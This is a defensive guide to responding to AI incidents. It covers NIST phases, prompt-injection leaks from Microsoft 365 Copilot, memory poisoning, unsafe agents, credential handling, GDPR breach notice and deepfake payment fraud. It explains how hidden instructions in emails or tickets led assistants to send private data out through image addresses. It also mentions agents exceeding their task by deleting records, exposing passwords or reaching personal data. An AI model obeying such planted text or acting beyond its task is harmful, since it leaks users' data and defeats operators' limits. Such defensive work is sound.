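# How to Respond to AI Incidents: Leaks, Deepfakes, Poisoned Memory, Unsafe Agents, Supply-Chain Compromise and Failed Audit Logs

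## What incident response is, and what an AI system adds to it

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, stopping, investigating and recovering from a harmful event in a computer system. Companies and public bodies keep or hire teams for it, and those teams usually follow phases that security practitioners settled on long before anyone deployed a language model. These teams now also handle AI failures. For example, a chatbot may show one customer another customer's data, an assistant may follow instructions that a stranger hid in a document, or a program with access to a database may delete records that nobody asked it to delete.

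In the United States, the main reference on incident response is Special Publication 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guidance to a 1991 predecessor. NIST issued the first edition numbered 800-61 in 2004, revised it in 2012 and published Revision 3 in April 2025.

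*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) separates events from incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update. For incidents, it uses a definition from US law, which covers any occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks or threatens to break a law, a security policy or a rule on acceptable use. A policy violation can therefore be an incident even without an intruder, which matters for AI systems.

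### The phases of a response

Earlier editions of 800-61 described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The security-training institute SANS splits the third phase into three, making six in total. A company's customer-support desk, at first without AI, can illustrate them. In this example, someone has stolen a support worker's password and is copying customer records.

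A company prepares before an incident happens. It lists its systems, decides who may shut them down, keeps logs and tests its backups. Backups are the only protective measure that Nelson and colleagues rate as high priority for incident response. The company also writes playbooks, each of which sets out the response steps for one kind of incident, in order, with named owners and decision points. For example, a playbook specifies who locks a stolen account, who works out which records leaked, and when to bring in lawyers.

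Detection begins with a sign of trouble, such as an alert about a large download at three in the morning. Most such signs are harmless, so an analyst has to decide whether this one meets the company's criteria for an incident and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues suggest prioritizing incidents by the importance of the affected system, the effect on data and the prospects of recovery, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

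Containment means stopping the harm from growing before anyone fully knows its cause. Here it means locking the worker's account. Some teams prefer to gather evidence by letting an intruder continue inside an isolated environment while they watch. The intruder may use the delay to reach other systems, and Nelson and colleagues want the legal department to discuss the plan first.

Eradication removes the cause. The team resets the password, deletes any malicious software and closes any extra accounts the intruder opened. It also looks for signs of the same intrusion on machines that nobody has reported, because a superficial search can leave the incident running elsewhere. Recovery returns systems to normal service. The team verifies a backup, restores altered records from it and watches the restored system for a while. In the review, the team writes down what happened and how it responded,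 and changes the parts of the playbook that failed.

### What Revision 3 changed

When NIST drew its circular model of incident response, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues argue that incidents are now frequent, that recovery can take weeks or months, and that lessons learned early are of little use if teams hold them for a meeting after the incident ends. They therefore rebuilt the guidance around the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk.

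Govern, Identify and Protect replace preparation. Govern covers policy and authority, such as who may switch off the support desk's database. Identify covers knowledge of the company's systems and risks, and Protect covers safeguards such as access limits and backups. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks. Respond covers managing, investigating, containing and eradicating the incident, and notifying the people affected. Recover covers restoration. Review, formerly the last step, is now a category within Identify called Improvement, which receives lessons from all six functions at any time.

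The revision also left out most of the practical detail in earlier editions, on the ground that techniques change too fast and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document. A team that wants to know how to isolate a language model has to look elsewhere, for example in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. CoSAI adopts the six functions in its opening guide but uses the older phases for its workflow. The phases are easier to follow during an incident because they come in the order people act. Nelson and colleagues let each organisation use whichever model suits it.

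### The parts of a deployed AI system

Suppose the company now gives the support desk an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. A customer writes that she has moved house. The agent reads her ticket, searches the help pages for the rule on address changes, looks up her record, edits the address and emails her a confirmation. The search, the lookup, the edit and the email are each a tool call, meaning one action that an agent takes through other software.

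An AI system has at least eight parts, and a responder who distinguishes them can act on each one separately instead of only turning the whole system on or off.

- The model is the trained network that produces the text. A responder can switch to an earlier version or to a different model. A company that rents its model from a provider can rarely do more than that, because the repair lies with the provider.
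- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the company writes for the agent, for example to edit only the record of the customer who opened the ticket. Staff can change it in minutes.
- The conversation context is everything the model reads in the current session: the ticket, earlier replies, the results of tool calls. Ending the session clears it.
- Retrieved documents are the help pages and old tickets that the agent looks up while it works. A responder can take a single page, or a whole collection, out of the search.
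- Persistent memory consists of records that the agent keeps between sessions and reads back later, such as a note that a customer prefers to be phoned. It survives the end of a session, so it needs a step of its own.
- Tools are the functions the agent can call. With the editing tool off and the lookup tool on, the agent can still answer questions while people make the changes.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. A responder can revoke them, which means cancelling them, or rotate them, which means replacing them with new ones.
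- Logs stop nothing, but they decide what the responder can find out. CoSAI's list of things to record includes the time, the identity that acted, the prompt, the output, the model version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and an identifier that ties one session's entries together.

Controls enforced by other software, such as disabling a tool or revoking a key, are more reliable than a stricter system prompt because they work whatever the model produces, while a prompt works only if the model follows it. When an agent is doing damage, it is therefore safer to use these controls first. Responders can change the prompt later as part of the repair.

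Logs have a different weakness because nobody can create them after an incident. Drawing on his work leading Amazon Web Services' customer response team, Saul (2026) reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that companies often lack the prompts, agent traces and model histories an investigator needs. Microsoft, drawing on its own response work, points to one reason. Developers give AI systems strong privacy settings, with little logging and short retention, which also leave investigators with less evidence. Microsoft advises resolving that conflict before an incident. The support desk, for instance, might keep full tool-call records while restricting who may read ticket text.

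### Four differences from an ordinary breach

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. For example, it may confuse two customers with the same name and overwrite one's record with the other's details. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those cases came from public media and predate today's agents, so the figure is a poor guide to current rates, but it is reason enough to write some playbooks for incidents without an attacker. In *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), NIST staff propose separate categories for attacks on AI and for harm from its misuse or malfunction.

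*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines the case without an attacker more exactly. It is written mainly for organisations that train and test powerful agents. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and those actions defeat limits that the operator set for the task or for human oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident has a system or information as its target. The agencies do not count prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions, as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker directed the agent's actions.

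In the first minutes, a responder often cannot tell an agent's mistake from an attack. A wrong address in a customer record looks the same whether the agent made an error or followed instructions in a malicious ticket. The first containment step should therefore work in both cases, as switching off the editing tool does. The distinction matters more for eradication, because the cause may be planted text or just an overly broad permission.

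Faults in an AI system are also harder to reproduce. With ordinary software, an engineer runs the input that caused the failure, sees it fail again, repairs the code and reruns the input. A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so one clean run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row with the fault still present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tests. It takes about 300 tests to bring that chance down to 5%, and this assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

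Microsoft therefore monitors the system under varied conditions after each repair. It also makes the repair in stages: it blocks or restricts the known harm within the first hour, extends the measures to related cases over the next day, and then corrects the underlying behaviour, however long that takes. Brennen says finding the cause can take weeks, and she wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. For the support desk, that plan could be as simple as a rota of people who can take over the record edits for two weeks.

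The third difference is that the agent logs in with the key the company issued to it. Security teams watch for strange logins and stolen passwords, which would have helped them catch the misuse of the worker's account but not the agent's. Editing customer records is also the agent's job, so only the details of its edits can reveal a problem, such as four hundred address changes in an hour or a change to a record that no open ticket concerns. A monitor has to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task, which ordinary access checks do not do.

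The response team can stop the agent by revoking its key, if they know which key to revoke. Saul finds that AI systems create service accounts, keys, tokens and trust relationships between agents that never get added to the team's inventory. When an attacker takes over one of these identities, the team cannot tell what it can access, how it is normally used or what will stop working without it. He recommends keeping a list that records each identity's human owner, its permissions, the business function it supports and a tested procedure for revoking it. If the support agent has its own key instead of sharing one with the billing system, the team can revoke it without halting billing.

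Finally, the harm can continue after the agent has stopped. Suppose a malicious ticket led the agent to save a note that a certain customer's requests need no identity check. This is memory poisoning, which means planting false facts or instructions in persistent memory so that they affect later sessions. The note remains after the session closes, and the agent reads it again the next day. Conventional incident responders face a similar problem with malware that survives a restart, but a virus scanner will not detect a plausible sentence in a database.

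Once the agent has changed an address, the warehouse may have sent a parcel there and the billing system may have copied the error. Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, corrects the record but also discards legitimate changes made since, and it cannot recall the parcel. The parcel calls for a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, such as sending a second parcel. Stopping the agent can also do damage. Saul has seen customers kill an agent and corrupt the systems that depended on its work. The same would happen here if the agent had deleted an old record and not yet written the new one. If the action in progress is harmless, it is better to let it finish and block the next one.

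### First containment steps

Published advice differs on whether to contain an incident or preserve evidence first. Microsoft gives containment priority over investigation, though the two run in parallel. CoSAI asks for forensic copies before containment, although its short-term measures include resetting memory and purging conversation history, which would destroy any evidence not yet copied. Responders can mostly avoid this conflict by suspending or isolating first and deleting later. The steps in the table follow that rule, and none of them needs to wait for a full copy while harm is still spreading.

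| Kind of incident | First containment step |
|---|---|
| Data leak: the agent shows or sends information to the wrong person | Switch off the feature or data source that exposes the information |
| Prompt injection: the agent follows an attacker's text | Disable the tools that edit or send, and isolate the text |
| Deepfake: synthetic or altered media passes for a real person or event | Hold the payment or account change it supports and check with the person through a known channel; for harmful images, block further sharing |
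| Poisoned memory | Stop the agent from reading or writing memory, and keep the store unchanged |
| Unsafe agent, no attacker: it deletes or changes things it should not | Block further tool calls that change data, and revoke the agent's write access |
| Supply-chain compromise: an attacker has altered outside software or a model that the system uses | Isolate the component and revoke every credential it could reach |
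| Failed audit log: entries are missing, lost or wrong | Suspend the agent's power to change data, and save the records that connected systems still hold |

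## From 2023: data leaks and prompt injection

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company's own account, traces the leak to a bug in redis-py, not to the language model. Redis-py is an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache of user information through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but when the leftover data was of the type the server expected, one user saw another's information. A change OpenAI made to its servers at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day caused a spike in cancelled requests.

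Besides the titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. After the shutdown, OpenAI found that the bug had also exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 and 10 a.m. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page during those nine hours. OpenAI therefore believed that very few people's details were seen, though it could not rule out earlier cases.

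A full shutdown was the natural response to this leak. Requests from all users went through shared connections, and the wrong data looked valid, so engineers could not simply block the bad replies or disconnect the affected accounts. The shutdown also did little further damage, because people then used ChatGPT mainly for conversation. The outage interrupted their chats, whereas an outage at the support desk might leave customer records half edited.

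OpenAI patched the bug, restored the service, and later restored all but a few hours of the chat history. It added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, and combined several data sources to identify the people affected. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information* (2023) reproduces a public statement that OpenAI posted on 24 March. The company also emailed subscribers. The email, which Vumetric's *A bug revealed ChatGPT users' chat history, personal and billing data* (2023) quotes, gave the nine-hour window, the page where the leak occurred and each item of billing data that a stranger might have seen, so recipients could judge their own risk.

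### EchoLeak and the leaks that followed

Prompt injection causes leaks that are harder to stop, because there may be no single line of code to fix. The best-documented early case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately showed Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

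*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what happened. The email contained instructions worded like ordinary business text. They had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Copilot then put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click anything and saw at most what looked like a broken image, so a company that waits for users to report such a leak may never hear of it.

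Any data Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk, including internal files and messages. Only Microsoft could repair the flaw, because it runs the service. It deployed a fix on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

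They had also been exposed for about four months to a flaw they did not know about. Only general precautions could have helped them then, such as narrowing what each employee can read or keeping email from outside the company out of Copilot's searches. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options for excluding outside email, though Copilot may then miss a message that the employee needs. After the disclosure, a customer could search its own records for unusual outgoing requests from the months before the fix.

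In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a similar leak, SearchLeak, in which one click on a Microsoft link could expose emails, calendar data and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft again made the repair itself. The remaining steps for customers, listed in ThreatCluster's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat*, were to watch for suspicious Copilot links and review allowlists, the lists of addresses that software may contact. In August Varonis reported another leak, CoSnitch. The attack's methods included memory poisoning, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

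On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click routes for taking data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs, the research team of a network-security company. Each attack began with an email containing hidden instructions. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft closed the routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. One route worked even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic. Cato knows of no real attacks using these routes, but it cannot inspect every customer's Copilot sessions, so a search of Microsoft's logs would be stronger evidence. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "too little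 progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. He explains that they become possible when a system has access to private data, is exposed to an attacker's text and can send data out. A responder can stop the leak by removing any one of these conditions, and the ability to send data out is usually the quickest to remove.

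### The procedure, in order

Suppose a stranger opens a support ticket whose text leads the agent to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. An alert on outgoing mail catches one of these emails. The steps below start from that alert.

1. Isolate the session. The team suspends it without deleting it, because its context contains both the injected text and the data the agent retrieved. Other sessions may have read the same ticket, so the next step covers the whole system.

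2. Cut the outward path. Here that means switching off the email tool, showing the agent's answers as plain text so that no images load, and blocking web requests, file sharing and any code that can reach the internet. This works even while nobody knows where the instructions came from. The team should also check routine uploads. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents had placed screenshots in public code repositories, some of them showing customer records.

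3. Switch the remaining tools to read-only. This does not stop a leak by itself, because the agent can still read private records. If the team cannot close every way out, it should disconnect the customer database as well. For data exposure, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, recommends disabling the affected data source and limiting the AI feature to a smaller group until the team understands the problem.

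4. Find and remove the injected source. The log of retrieved documents shows what the agent read before it misbehaved. The team takes the ticket out of the search index and keeps a copy where no agent can read it. It then looks for attachments, quoted replies and summaries that repeat the text, and for notes in persistent memory, which need a repair of their own. A familiar sender is no reason to skip a document. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, which it had used as an anti-abuse measure, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

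5. Search for other sessions that read the source. The team searches by the ticket's identifier and then by its wording, to catch copies. A leak that someone notices once may have happened many times. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that exposed working passwords after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. No attacker was needed for that, so the search should include sessions with the same behaviour as well as those with the same text.

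6. List the data exposed. It helps to keep separate lists of the data found in outgoing messages, the data the agent retrieved in affected sessions, and the data it could have retrieved where logs are missing. The first list contains known leaks. The others contain possible ones, and the team shortens them as evidence comes in.

7. Replace exposed secrets. Any password or key that appeared in an affected session needs replacing, even if no answer displayed it. The security company Dragos tested what happens to secrets in prompts by sending about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Outsiders visited the addresses and used decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, as BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports. The order in which to cancel credentials matters too,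 and the supply-chain incidents of 2025 are the better guide to that.

8. Test before reopening. The team tries the original ticket, reworded versions, and the same instructions in an attachment or a help page. It also tries every way out directly, for instance by making the email tool send to a forbidden address. A tool that enforces the rule in software should refuse every time, so this test needs far fewer repetitions than a test of the model's behaviour. The ReLeak case is a reason to run it even where the documentation describes a block. Features then return one at a time, under closer monitoring.

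### Why blocking a phrase is not enough

The quickest repair is to block the sentence that caused the leak. This is worth doing in the first minutes because it stops identical tickets, but an attacker can reword, translate or encode the request. A support desk has to accept ordinary prose, so it can't restrict its input the way a bank-card field can reject anything except digits. A filter that blocks every ticket asking the agent to email an address also blocks customers who need an email sent.

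In EchoLeak, the attacker's email passed Microsoft's classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, because it read like a request to a human colleague. Microsoft calls lists of allowed and blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution" and recommends improved classifiers and systemic fixes instead. For prompt injection, the systemic fixes deserve more confidence, because a better classifier may catch more attacks but an attack worded differently can still pass it.

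Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text so that the model treats it as information, not as a command. This is more general than blocking a specific phrase, but it still fails if the model follows a command in the marked text. They also propose access control based on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. For example, once the agent has read a stranger's ticket, the database could deny it access to any other customer's record for the rest of the session, however persuasive the ticket was.

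Blocking a phrase also does not retrieve data that has already leaked, find the other sessions or replace a stolen password, and these tasks make up most of the procedure above.

### Microsoft's three stages at the support desk

The support desk can follow Microsoft's three stages of repair: the first hour, the next 24 hours and the fix at the source. Suppose the alert arrives at 10:00 on a Tuesday.

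By 11:00, the team has suspended the session, switched off outgoing email and images, made the other tools read-only and removed the ticket from the search. Microsoft's examples for this stage are blocking known bad inputs, applying filters and restricting access. In this case the team relies mostly on restricting access.

Over the next day, the team looks for related cases. Microsoft expects thousands of items at this stage and uses automation because people cannot review them quickly enough. The support desk searches all its tickets for similar text and all its sessions for the ticket's identifier. If 31 sessions read the ticket and four of them then sent an email, staff can review those four by hand. If the company uses a language model to search the tickets, that model will also read the malicious text, so it should have no tools and no access to customer records.

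The lasting fix takes longer. The company cannot retrain its rented model, but it can restrict the model's tools. It can set the database to return only the record of the customer who opened the ticket, and the email tool to send only to the address that was on file when the ticket arrived. If the tool used the current address instead, an attacker could have the agent change the address and then send the email.

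The scheme suits this example well, with two reservations. The first hour begins when someone notices the leak, and the ticket may be weeks old by then. The search has to go back to the day the ticket arrived, which is possible only if the company has kept its logs that long. The final stage may also depend on another company. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after the first report, and few support desks could have staff handle every email for that long. The company should therefore be able to lift each emergency measure separately, so that it can restore safe functions while it waits. For instance, it could resume automated email to addresses already on file within days, while keeping links and images off.

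### Notice of a personal-data breach

Once the team knows that customer data has leaked, the law may require it to notify others. The European Union's main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An injected ticket and a caching bug can both cause one. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not yet a breach, which is why the lack of known attacks mattered to customers exposed to EchoLeak. A company without logs may be unable to tell whether a flaw has led to a breach.

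Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. No notice is required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the notice is late, the controller must explain why. The notice covers the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact point. The controller can supply this information in phases, and it must keep its own record of every breach, including those it does not report.

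The 72 hours include nights and weekends. At the support desk, a cautious team counts from the alert on Tuesday at 10:00, so its deadline is Friday at 10:00. The search for other sessions should have produced a rough count by Wednesday, but the lasting fix will probably be unfinished. The team can say so in the first notice. The law allows later additions, so waiting for a complete investigation would only risk missing the deadline.

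Article 34 adds a duty to inform affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, but it sets no deadline in hours. OpenAI's 2023 email is a useful model for what the notice should contain, because customers can act on a list of exposed items more easily than on a general apology. The notice can also follow Microsoft's advice to say what the team knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each.

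The duty applies whether a person or a program obtained the data. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach reported to Spain's data protection agency in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying them. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would have a single entry point for incident reports, and that talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun. The Council also wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches require notification, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in November that no obligation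 had yet changed. The 72-hour limit therefore still applies. Companies with customers outside the EU also have other deadlines, which are easier to list before an incident than during one.

### What the provider does and what the deployer does

The provider supplies the model or the finished assistant, and the deployer uses it with its own staff and data. How they divide incident response depends on what the deployer bought.

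| Task | Finished assistant, such as Copilot | Own agent on a rented model, such as the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model or its built-in filters | Provider | Provider |
| Repair the tools and the display of answers | Provider | Deployer |
| Limit what the assistant can read | Deployer, through permissions and settings | Deployer |
| Find affected sessions | Both, since each has different logs | Mainly deployer |
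| Notify the authority and the people affected | Usually deployer | Usually deployer |

The last row follows from the GDPR's distinction between a controller and a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. A business that gives Copilot access to its customers' data is normally the controller for that data, and Microsoft the processor. The processor has to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller tells the authority. A provider that offers a service directly to the public and decides how to use the data is itself a controller. OpenAI was the controller for ChatGPT subscribers' data in 2023 and wrote to the subscribers directly.

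The law sets no number of hours within which a processor must notify the deployer, so the deployer may want one in the contract. The deployer also needs a contact at the provider who can answer during an incident, and a list of questions to ask them: which accounts the flaw affected, between which dates, what data left, and which logs the provider will keep. A provider's announcement that customers need take no action doesn't cover these questions. It means that the software no longer needs a repair, but the deployer may still have to replace passwords and notify people.

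## From 2024: deepfake fraud and harmful synthetic images

An organisation can suffer an AI incident without running any AI. Criminals use deepfakes, such as a fake video of a chief executive, to trick employees into sending them money. The victim has no model to switch off, and finance staff, the bank and the police handle the fraud. When a company's own product makes harmful images of real people, the company has to disable a feature, take the images down and help the people shown in them. In *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's trust and safety staff, Kumakaw separates incidents that concern a model's output from cybersecurity incidents, and wants a single owner to lead the response across teams. CoSAI's library has no deepfake playbook, so responders have to assemble one from police and regulators' advice and past cases.

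### Arup and the Singapore recovery

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. He joined a video meeting with people he took to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then transferred HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), making 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes a police officer who said that everyone else in the meeting was an impersonation that the fraudsters had built from public video and audio. The employee had put aside some early suspicions, Fortune (2024) reports, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

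The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a similar fraud against a finance director in Singapore in March 2025. Someone posing as the chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp, a supposed lawyer had him sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a deepfake of the chief executive appeared in a Zoom meeting. He paid just over US$499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, he became suspicious and called his bank, HSBC, which immediately told the police Anti-Scam Centre.

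| | Arup, 2024 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Mid-January | 24 March |
| Payments | 15 over a week, to five accounts | One, on 26 March |
| Discovery | About a week after first contact | 27 March |
| First known report | To police, 29 January | To the bank, 27 March |
| Position at that point | About US$25.6 million sent | US$499,000 sent, and withheld by police on 28 March |

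The Singapore case was reported a day after the payment. By then, the fraudsters had moved more than US$494,000 from the first account to Hong Kong, leaving only about US$5,000. Police in Singapore traced the transfer and asked their Hong Kong counterparts for help, and they withheld the full amount there the following day. A few more days' delay might have given the fraudsters time to move it again.

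Early discovery also stopped the next payment, which would have been nearly three times the size of the first. At Arup, the 15 transfers averaged about US$1.7 million, so a phone call to head office after the first one could have saved most of the money even if the bank had recovered nothing.

The two cases differed in more than speed, so its effect can't be isolated. A single payment is easier to trace than 15, and the Singapore police could use FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam centres that seven jurisdictions set up in October 2024, after the Arup fraud. A larger Singapore case also suggests that speed matters. Between 13 and 17 April 2026, a company sent US$36.3 million to two local accounts after its chief executive took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the group's chairman. Fintech News Singapore reports that police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore, but that about US$26.5 million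 had already gone to Hong Kong.

### Stopping and recalling a payment

Suppose a clerk at the company with the support desk has paid an invoice after a video call with someone who appeared to be the finance director, and the caller now wants a second payment. The clerk's manager should first hold every pending payment the caller asked for and anything else due to the same recipients, including scheduled transfers, along with any recent changes to a supplier's bank details. The manager doesn't need to confirm that the call was a deepfake before doing this.

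The clerk meanwhile phones the company's bank and asks for a recall, a request to the receiving bank to send the money back. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* also tells victims to ask for a hold-harmless letter or letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank against claims if it returns the money. A recall can fail if the account is already empty, so the company should file the police report at the same time, with the account numbers, amounts and times. In the United States, the report goes to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If a case meets the criteria, the centre's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account.

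Someone else calls the real finance director on a number from the company directory, never one from the message or the meeting invitation. This check exposed the fraud at Arup and in the April 2026 case. It takes a few minutes and can be done during the call to the bank. If the director doesn't answer, the recall should go ahead anyway, because waiting for certainty may lose the whole amount, while a mistaken recall delays a genuine payment.

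The team then saves the meeting invitation, chat messages, phone numbers, email headers, connection records and any recording. Messaging apps can delete chats automatically, so the clerk should turn that setting off and leave the conversation in place. At this stage, the team only needs to keep the originals unaltered and note who saved them. The team should also check for intruders in the company's email. The fraudsters may have needed only public videos to copy a face, but knowledge of a real invoice suggests that they had read someone's messages.

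Finally, the company warns its staff the same day, because the fraudsters may try a colleague next. The warning should say that no confidentiality agreement prevents anyone from calling a known number. In Singapore, the agreement made secrecy look like part of the job. Staff should also expect fraudulent offers to recover the money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about fake recovery services in 2025, including some about fraudsters who posed as employees of the FBI's complaint centre.

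### How much money comes back

The FBI's team handled 3,574 domestic cases in 2025 and froze $507 million (61%) of the $833 million that victims had sent. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports totals of 3,900 cases and $679 million frozen out of $1.16 billion (58%). If these totals include the domestic cases, the other 330 or so involved roughly $327 million, of which banks froze a little over half. Those cases averaged about $1 million each, compared with $233,000 for a domestic case.

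A company that reports quickly therefore has a fair chance of stopping the money, even when it has gone abroad. But it should not count on getting 58% back, because the figures cover only cases that the team took on, which leaves out many late reports, and frozen money has not yet been returned. The figures also cover every kind of payment fraud. ASIS International reports that the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million, but it gives no separate recovery rate for them.

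### Whether detection can carry the response

People are poor at catching a fake during a call, although that would be the simpler defence. In 2025 the identity-verification company iProov showed 2,000 people in the UK and the US a mix of real and fake images and videos, and only 0.1% of them judged every item correctly. A perfect score is a strict standard, and iProov sells an alternative to human judgement, but the Arup employee also paid despite having doubts.

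Deepfake detectors do better under test conditions than in practice. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors' scores on a standard accuracy measure were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both improved since then, so the exact numbers will have changed.

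Because fraud is rare, even a good deepfake detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company holds 10,000 video calls a month, one of which is fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It will raise about 100 false alarms a month. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and staff who learn this will start to ignore them. Calling back before every large payment to a new account might take only 20 phone calls a month.

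In some of these frauds, a detector could also correctly pass unedited portions of a meeting that was fraudulent as a whole. In May 2026, police published material from another fabricated Zoom meeting, which appeared to include Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister and staff of the investment firm BlackRock. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials* (2026) says the fraudsters edited only some portions with deepfake technology. One victim of this scheme lost at least S$4.9 million, according to Malay Mail (2026).

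Detection can therefore support the response but isn't enough on its own. An alarm is a good reason to hold a payment, and a forensic report may help the police later, but the lack of an alarm doesn't justify releasing the money. Detection is often irrelevant to harmful images, because a picture can humiliate the person in it even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

### The Grok image incident

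Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users could post a photo of someone on X and ask Grok's account to change it, and the account would publish the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

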